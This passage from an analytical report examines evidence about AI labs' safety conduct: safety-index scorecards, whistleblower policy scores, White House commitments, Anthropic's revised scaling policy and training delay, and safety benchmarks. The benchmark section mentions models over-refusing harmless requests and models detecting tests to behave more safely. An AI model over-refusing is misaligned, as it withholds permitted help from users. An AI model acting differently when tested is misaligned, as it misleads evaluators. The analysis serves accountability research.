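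The cleanest comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine returning companies. This would rule out effects from new questions and new companies, but not from the change in who wrote the reports. Wan and colleagues do compare the wording of companies' answers over time, but they give examples rather than a score.

Such a score would be fragile for a single company, since losing one of the nine indicators would lower it by 11 percentage points. If a company's answers changed on five indicators, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. A company would need to lose six indicators and gain none for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

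Pooling all nine companies gives 81 pairs of answers, enough to detect a broad shift. If inconsistent scoring alone flipped one answer in ten at random, the pooled score would usually move by less than 7 percentage points, so a larger change would probably be real. But the nine repeated indicators cover few topics. They leave out some of the topics that matter most for safety, because every indicator on accountability and on monitoring after release, including the one on whistleblower protection, was new in 2025.

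The team could measure the effect of changing the questions by scoring one year's disclosures twice, once with the old questions and once with the new ones. Since the companies and disclosures would be identical, any difference between the two averages would come from the questions. This would add work to a project that already took a year, though the AI agent could do some of the searching.

### Letter grades from a panel

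The AI Safety Index tries to measure something harder and relies more on judgement. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on each company from public documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey they send to the companies. Reviewers read the evidence and give letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each area. It then averages the six areas with equal weight, although information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four.

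The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks. SaferAI's scheme covers how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, but in 2026 they also used evidence SaferAI had gathered. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because a mistake in the shared evidence could affect both.

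These are the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition and in the one that followed in July 2026:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Only in 2026 |
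| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Only in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | | Not in 2026 |

The institute's key findings single out Meta's improvement and xAI's deterioration, but DeepSeek fell slightly further than xAI.

Letter grades can make a tiny change look meaningful. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the 2.3 boundary between a C+ and a C. The Future of Life Institute printed both grades for OpenAI, a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beside it.

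A steady overall score can also hide changes that cancel out. Anthropic's overall score stayed almost the same while its risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+ and its safety frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B−. The rise in the frameworks grade is surprising because a reviewer in the same edition criticized Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause development.

### The survey, the new questions and the panel

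Meta and xAI are also the two companies that answered one survey but not the other. Answering is one of the ten indicators under information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, answering would add at most 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That is a third of Meta's rise and a seventh of xAI's fall. The indirect effect could be larger, since the answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. But a score can fall as far as xAI's without a change in survey participation, because DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell further.

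The institute added two indicators in 2026, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. Both are in the current harms area, so they can directly affect only a sixth of the overall score. They can't explain much of xAI's fall, because xAI already had an F in that area. Meta's grade there fell from a D+ to a D−, and one reviewer mentioned a jury's $375 million finding against the company over children's safety. The new indicators probably made Meta's overall rise smaller.

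A change in the panel's standards looks more important. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from a D to an F for governance, although the evidence on three of the four governance indicators had not changed. In both editions, each was an ordinary for-profit company, had no public whistleblower policy, and scored 0.0 for policy quality. xAI also fell from a D to an F, and its policy score stayed at 1.0.

The reviewers probably became stricter about missing evidence. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, they disagreed about how to treat it. Some found little to evaluate at the lower-ranked companies, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either. Two of the eight reviewers had left since the winter and one had joined. In the institute's winter edition, an area's grade could be based on as few as three reviewers. If one of those three were replaced by someone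 who graded a full letter lower, the area's score would drop by a third of a point.

Outsiders can partly correct for a stricter panel by comparing Meta and xAI with the other low scorers, much as researchers compared English hospitals with Scottish ones. The scores of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fell by an average of 0.30 points. Relative to that average, Meta gained about 0.5 points and xAI lost only about 0.2. The comparison assumes the panel became equally stricter with all five companies, which nobody can check while the individual grades are confidential. The institute could help without revealing those grades by publishing a separate average for the six reviewers who served both times.

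Meta's rise therefore seems to reflect something Meta did. Its grades improved in four of the six areas, most in information sharing, where it went from a D− to a D+. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing by its own staff and outsiders. More testing should make a lab safer if the lab acts on the results, but a more detailed framework and a completed survey may only make the lab easier to grade.

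### The same answers, scored twice

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and these ratings offer a rare chance to see how noisy the measurement is. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the institute reused xAI's answers from the previous edition. Even so, it scored six items differently than in its winter table. For example, anonymous reporting fell from 5 to 0, and confidentiality rose from 0 to 4. These changes can't have come from anything xAI did, though they roughly cancelled out.

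Google, Meta and OpenAI all fell from 10 to 0 on anonymous reporting in the same edition. It's unlikely that three companies closed their anonymous channels within about seven months, and the evidence sheets still link to OpenAI's and Meta's hotlines. A stricter reading of the criterion or an error is a more plausible explanation.

A score can also change because its source changed. In late 2025 Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy, so the institute scored its survey answers. By mid-2026 the institute could read the policy itself. Anthropic's average rose from 4.7 to 5.7, partly because its score for making the policy accessible rose from 0 to 10. But its score for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort fell from 10 to 0. The written policy may offer less protection than the survey answer described, or the institute may have judged it by a stricter standard.

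Google still publishes no such policy. It scored 5.6 based on its survey answers, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4 for a public policy. Since the institute can't verify survey answers, Google's score depends on how accurately Google describes a document that outsiders can't see. A company in that position has little reason to publish the document and risk a lower score.

### Meta's whistleblowing policy

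Meta's policy score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions. Over half of the rise came from four items on provisions specific to AI, such as protection for staff who report that the company is violating its own safety framework. Meta got 0 on all four in 2025, when it didn't answer the survey, and full marks on three in 2026. However, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks, so if the marks were for that procedure, Meta received them before its staff could use it.

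The institute also looks at how companies treat people who speak out. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. Meta argued that the book violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said that he couldn't promote it either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's defence is that she signed the agreement voluntarily. A US labour board had earlier found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

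The reviewers raised Meta's governance grade from a D to a D+, even though they marked the company down for enforcing the agreement and suppressing other dissent.

The case bears on one of the 29 items, which covers whether a company explicitly states that non-disparagement agreements can't stop people from raising safety concerns. Meta scored 0 on it both times. OpenAI got a 7, and Anthropic and Google each got a 9 in 2026. The case doesn't prove that Meta would punish an engineer for reporting a dangerous model through its hotline. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy and published a book, and many companies that treat internal reports well would still object to a book.

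An average hides a gap like this because high marks elsewhere offset it. In 2026 Meta got a 10 for training its staff and another for protecting the people who investigate reports. Neither measure helps an engineer who has signed a non-disparagement agreement and has read about the fines. Raters could cap the overall score when a company gets a 0 on an essential protection.

Meta has probably become more open about its policy, and it may have improved the policy as well. Neither the policy score nor the memoir dispute shows whether its staff are more willing to report a danger.

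### What the scorecards have achieved

Despite these problems, scorecards let outsiders see things they otherwise couldn't. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators unchanged in 2026 so that readers could follow each company over time, and it publishes the evidence behind its grades. Readers needed both the unchanged indicators and the published evidence to notice that DeepSeek's governance grade fell while most of the evidence stayed the same.

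Keeping the same questions also has drawbacks, since companies learn them and some go out of date. Wan and colleagues had good reasons to rewrite theirs. The original indicators didn't cover the protocols that AI agents use, for instance, and companies could earn points for uninformative answers. A rater could keep a fixed core of perhaps thirty indicators and replace some of the others each year. The core would show the trend, and the new questions would expose narrow preparation, as Florida's new formula for school grades did.

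Scorecards have also led companies to publish facts for the first time. Wan and colleagues cite the new information in the 2024 reports, as well as disclosures about how companies protect model weights. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to secure their model weights found that 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the change exactly. A description doesn't prove that the weights are secure, but security experts can criticise it, and a regulator can hold the company to it.

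Some of the disclosures are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A company trying only to raise its grade would have had good reason to leave both answers blank.

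## Promises and responses as evidence of conduct

Scorecards mostly measure what labs have written down. Outsiders can also look at what a lab did after it made a promise, or after someone found a dangerous flaw in one of its models. This record is most informative when the right action required a sacrifice, because even a lab that cares little about safety will keep a promise that is easy to keep.

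### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and Apple signed up a year later. The promises included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), guarding their model weights, and rewarding outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from the original text. It scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

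Two researchers scored each company separately, as was done for the transparency index, but initially agreed on only 75.6% of the scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the companies promised to protect children and advance privacy, but the text doesn't specify how much would be enough.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The highest-scoring promise, with an average of 92%, was to use watermarks and similar methods to show that AI made an image or recording. The lowest-scoring promise was to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because they scored Palantir 0% in one count and 100% in the other. In both counts, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0% on this promise.

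Some points took no effort. Half of the companies don't make models that produce images or sound, so they automatically got all four points for watermarking. That added 13 percentage points to their scores, as much as Apple earned in total. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

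Companies sometimes graded themselves generously. Salesforce credited itself for paying outsiders who report security bugs, but didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public model documentation as sharing information with others, although a separate promise covered public reporting.

A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only documents that the companies themselves had released, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company with excellent security could score zero for it by not describing its defences publicly, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting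 child exploitation there.

It's also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. Someone could test this by applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they did because of it.

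### Rewriting the pledge to pause

Stopping work on a valuable model costs a lab far more than publishing a report. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared danger thresholds. Readers who suspect bias can check this finding by comparing the old and new texts. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

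Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has no such promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare the versions in detail. These are some of the main changes:

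| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No equivalent promise |
| Competitors | Start with strong safeguards, and perhaps lower them if rivals lack similar ones | Start with weaker safeguards, and add more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at a higher capability level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
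| Models that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty; the threshold is now a model that doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only staff use |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed exceptions. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic had dropped much of the pledge, on paper, before 2026. Williams and Freund say that the company nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding, and didn't correct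 people who believed it.

OpenAI made a similar change. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could not continue developing a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The duty to announce is valuable because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used the exception.

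Both companies have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they attached heavy conditions. Several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. No company has promised to go first, so the endorsements do not yet commit any company to slow or pause.

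### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a lab that stops alone may achieve nothing. Less careful developers would take the lead, and the lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this argument with made-up numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a lab moves fast itself, and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

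That calculation assumes that nobody follows. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred others to act. Suppose that a pause has a probability *q* of starting a coordinated slowdown, and that such a slowdown gives a 90% chance of a good outcome. Pausing is then better if

0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

which requires *q* to be above two thirds. Few people would put it that high, so on these numbers Anthropic is right. But the 80% and 60% are a lab's own opinion of itself and its rivals. Any lab that considers itself the careful one can use the same argument to keep going, and they can't all be right.

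Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that depend less on its opinion of itself. It said its tests could no longer establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some safeguards, such as RAND's highest security standard for model weights, may be impossible for one company alone. RAND described meeting that standard as "currently not possible".

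Williams and Freund also note that, under the old policy, declaring a dangerous capability could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare one. A pledge like that can make a lab's risk assessments less reliable, even if the lab never openly breaks it.

### Honest revisions and retreats

A lab can change a promise because it has learned something or because keeping it has become inconvenient. One clue is whether it announced the change before the promise applied. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher capability levels, but the same announcement admits that some models had clearly approached the thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. OpenAI added its exception about three months before it first treated a model as having "high" capability in biology. Both companies announced their changes before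 the old rules clearly applied, but not long before those rules might have become burdensome.

Announcing a change early is fairer to people who rely on the promise, but outsiders then never find out whether the lab would have kept it. A lab that always revises its promises just before they apply can truthfully claim that it has never broken one.

Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy are more convincing if they involve something new. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and its original policy took into account that some might be reckless, so competition alone doesn't explain the change. Ambiguous test results and slow governments are better explanations, because Anthropic could not have been sure of either in advance.

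A lab that gives a sincere reason should also act on it later. If the problem is that no company can safely pause alone, Anthropic should push for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026 Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. In November Amodei proposed a law with mandatory testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast companies use new models to build better ones. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs. This supports Anthropic's explanation, although proposing a law is much easier than obeying one.

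What the lab offers in place of the promise also matters. Anthropic's new risk reports could embarrass it, since they are supposed to explain why it went ahead despite a risk. However, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. Those promises would have been a fairly small burden, so leaving them out counts slightly against the company.

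Finally, outsiders can check how openly the lab described the change. Zhu found that labs' accounts of their revisions tend to leave out weakened commitments. Anthropic did better here, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from the implied pledge to pause.

Observers still disagree about how to judge the revision. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. The revision seems to have been both honest and a retreat. It should reduce confidence in any lab's promises about expensive future actions, but it provides little evidence about Anthropic's existing safeguards, which stayed the same.

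### After someone reports a flaw

How labs respond when outsiders find problems with their models is also evidence of their conduct. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

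Most of the findings didn't require a response, but Casper and colleagues identified 211 as adverse results about a particular model or developer that might pose a safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86.0%) they found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

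Some of the flaws in that 86% may still have been fixed. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the flaw. It might keep quiet for security reasons, since describing a fix can help attackers find the same weakness in other models. General improvements in training might also remove a flaw from a new model without anyone connecting them to a particular report. For the most recent findings, companies had at most about three months to respond before the study came out.

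On the other hand, a public response doesn't guarantee that the fix works. Let *f* be the share of the 154 flaws that companies fixed without a qualifying response, and *g* the share of the other 25 for which the documented measure worked. The share of all 179 that they fixed is

(154*f* + 25*g*) / 179

If *f* is 50% and *g* is 80%, companies fixed 54% of the flaws. If *f* is 10% and *g* is still 80%, they fixed 20%. The study doesn't report *f* or *g*, so the true share could be almost anything. To narrow the range, companies could disclose when and how they dealt with each of the 154 flaws, and outside assessors could retest the models.

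The 86% is better evidence about accountability. When someone reports a significant hazard, the public usually can't tell whether the company acted on it. Companies have little reason to change that on their own, because crediting a finding means admitting the model had a serious flaw. If raters started scoring companies on their responses, the number of responses that credit a finding would probably rise quickly, though perhaps only because companies wrote up repairs they were making anyway.

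The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of those cases involved binding action. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to be required to fix deficiencies, and testers to have a way to report failed checks to the relevant people outside the company. Such a requirement would also make a company's silence more informative, since a company with no fix to show would be breaking a rule.

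### Why expensive actions are better evidence

Economists have a theory of when actions reveal something that words don't. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as getting one is harder for less able people. If getting a degree were equally hard for everyone, it wouldn't show who was able, no matter how hard that was.

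For AI labs, the difference may come from how much they value safety itself. Let *K* be the cost of an action, *R* the benefit to the lab's reputation, and *V* the value the lab places on the extra safety. The lab will act if

R + V > K

Suppose the reputational benefit *R* is 5, and *V* is 3 for a careful lab and 0 for a careless one. If publishing a policy costs 1, both labs will publish. If delaying a model costs 7, only the careful lab will delay, so outsiders can tell the two apart. But if *R* rises to 8, the careless lab will delay its model too. The relevant cost is therefore what remains after subtracting the lab's rewards.

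Real labs are less predictable than this, so an expensive action is evidence that a lab is careful, but not proof. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 60% of careful labs would delay a model compared with 20% of careless ones. If the lab delays a model, the probability that it is careful rises to 75%. That is just enough to justify giving it credit if the outsider thinks crediting a careless lab is three times as bad as denying credit to a careful one.

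### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security.

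The delay appears to be a substantial sacrifice. US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could erase a good part of any lead Anthropic has. A delay may also set a lab back further than it used to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety for six weeks would also divert more than eleven person-years of work.

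But Anthropic's net loss from the delay may be much smaller. Its smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic's shares, listed eleven days before the announcement, rose 15.9% on the day it was made. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons and one day's rise doesn't show that they liked it. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit.

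Outsiders don't know what Anthropic would have done if it hadn't announced a pause. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the announcement would describe a normal gap between two training runs. Someone replied that faking a pause so publicly would be outrageous and that an employee would expose it. That's reasonable, but it assumes employees feel safe enough to speak out. Dated training plans and records of computing use would be better evidence, and Anthropic has both.

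The six-week delay may also do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group says that its model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is low because Anthropic is holding back one training run while the rest of its research continues.

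However, the forecast doesn't measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. The extra weeks could be far more valuable than three days if they let the company fix a weakness that would have allowed a foreign government to steal the model, but they might add almost nothing if its security and alignment teams would have finished the same work by January anyway. The delay deserves little credit for gaining the world time, and outsiders can't yet judge how safely Anthropic will train the model.

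Anthropic's decision in January will be informative. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. A second delay would set the company back further, and it would bring less praise because the first has already been publicized. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory. It could make that decision easier to check by publishing specific security and alignment goals before it starts.

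*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a less dramatic measure that may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, which the company calls an experiment. According to Lifland, doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own version is much weaker than the one it wants the law to require, which fits its argument that labs can't go far alone.

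One expensive decision is also poor evidence about a lab's conduct in general. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic takes those two concerns seriously. But when Amodei was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

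Labs also choose which sacrifices to publicise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into its choice in ways that aren't obvious. A fair record would have to include the times the company could have held back a model and didn't, which it would rarely announce.

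### When a framework becomes enforceable

California, New York and the European Union now require the companies they cover to publish safety frameworks, so having one is much weaker evidence about a company than it was in 2023. The framework's contents can be better evidence, because California can fine a company for violating its own framework. A company that adds a demanding promise the law didn't require has taken on a risk it could have avoided.

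Outsiders need to check which document a promise is in. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The voluntary policy includes a new safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Missing a goal would be embarrassing, but the company has tried to make clear that this wouldn't break a promise.

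Legal duties also affect how much credit a lab deserves for new measures. Anthropic presented its risk reports as an improvement in transparency, and Williams and Freund think they help make up for dropping the pledge to pause. But they note that the reports look broadly consistent with what California's law and the EU's code of practice already call for. Anthropic may therefore have replaced the pledge partly with information it had to provide anyway, though perhaps to regulators and in less detail.

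The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest labs; Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares. The threat of an investigation probably matters more, because investigators can demand records that journalists and raters never see. An official finding that a lab broke its own rules would also be much harder to dismiss than a critic's blog post.

Enforcement can lead a lab to weaken its written promises even as its conduct improves. Suppose the invented lab with the whistleblower policy has promised to answer every report within ninety days, but often takes longer. Once a regulator can punish it for missing the deadline, its lawyers might extend the deadline to 120 days, and its managers might hire a second investigator to meet it. Someone scoring the text would mark the lab down, although its engineers would now get their answers sooner. The lawyers might instead replace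 the deadline with "within a reasonable time", and an engineer who had heard nothing after six months would have no clear violation to report.

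## Safety test scores and the models behind them

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the questions are requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and the score is the share of questions that the model handles safely. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, which outsiders can't do with a lab's hard decisions, so these scores are easier to check than a panel's grades or a promise.

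A safety score can rise without users getting a safer model. The lab may have made the model refuse too much, submitted whichever of many versions happened to score highest, or trained on material close to the test. The model may also have detected the test and behaved more safely than usual.

### What the benchmarks measure

Some safety scores rise as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and reasoning tests, and compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether it recognises everyday moral considerations. A lab could raise both scores by training a larger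 model and then present the increase as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

Such a rise may reflect real improvement, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful whatever the reason. But on other tests, more capable models did worse. The correlation between capability and score was −0.67 on a test of whether models avoid repeating the user's preferred answer, and −0.88 on one that scores models higher for not knowing facts useful for biological weapons. A lab that reported only truthfulness scores could show steady progress while its models became more dangerous.

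Ren and colleagues asked the developers of new safety benchmarks to report how far their scores track capability. Two studies in 2026 went further and used methods from exam design to find out what the scores measure. The larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), covers answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions across eight safety benchmarks. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models.

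Item response theory separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the version they used, the probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ is 1 and a is 2, the model gets an easy question (b = −1) right 98% of the time and a hard one (b = 2) right 12% of the time.

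Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then worked out how many underlying traits would explain the results. One trait explained only 47% of the variation, compared with 69% for two and 77% for three, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a lab can't use progress on one as evidence of progress on the other.

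The third trait is less certain, and by one statistical criterion two traits were enough. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two that the researchers scored by searching answers for set phrases. A model may therefore score similarly on both partly because of how it words refusals.

A single benchmark can measure several traits at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public ranking that averages several benchmarks. Four of its datasets seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three, the average pass rate was already 92–94%, which leaves little room to show progress. On the fourth, HarmBench, a single trait predicted the models' answers poorly. Predictions improved a lot with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

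Copyright accounts for a quarter of HarmBench's questions. If a model went from refusing half of those requests to refusing all of them, its score would rise by about 12.5 percentage points, even if it were just as willing to help with a weapon as before.

### Refusing too much

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' abilities on the two. Both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that only look dangerous. For example, a nurse might ask how much of a painkiller is an overdose. Models that score well at refusing harmful requests therefore tend to refuse harmless ones like this too, and a lab can raise its refusal scores by making its model refuse more of everything.

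An average score can hide an increase in over-refusal. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is devoted to over-refusal. If a lab made its model stricter and it gained 10 points on each of the five but lost 30 on OR-Bench-Hard, its unweighted average would still rise by 2.5 points.

Whether that is score inflation depends on the target. A model that refuses everything is hard to misuse, so a stricter model may prevent some harm. But it also withholds useful help, and its users may switch to one with weaker safeguards. Past some point, refusing more requests no longer improves safety, as in other cases of extremal Goodhart.

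Labs could publish a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side. Suppose a new model refuses 95% of harmful requests, up from 80%. If it still refuses only 5% of harmless ones, it has become better at telling the two apart, but if that rate has risen from 5% to 40%, it has mostly become stricter.

### Submitting the best of many versions

The best-documented case of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on capability, not safety. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that both lead authors work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

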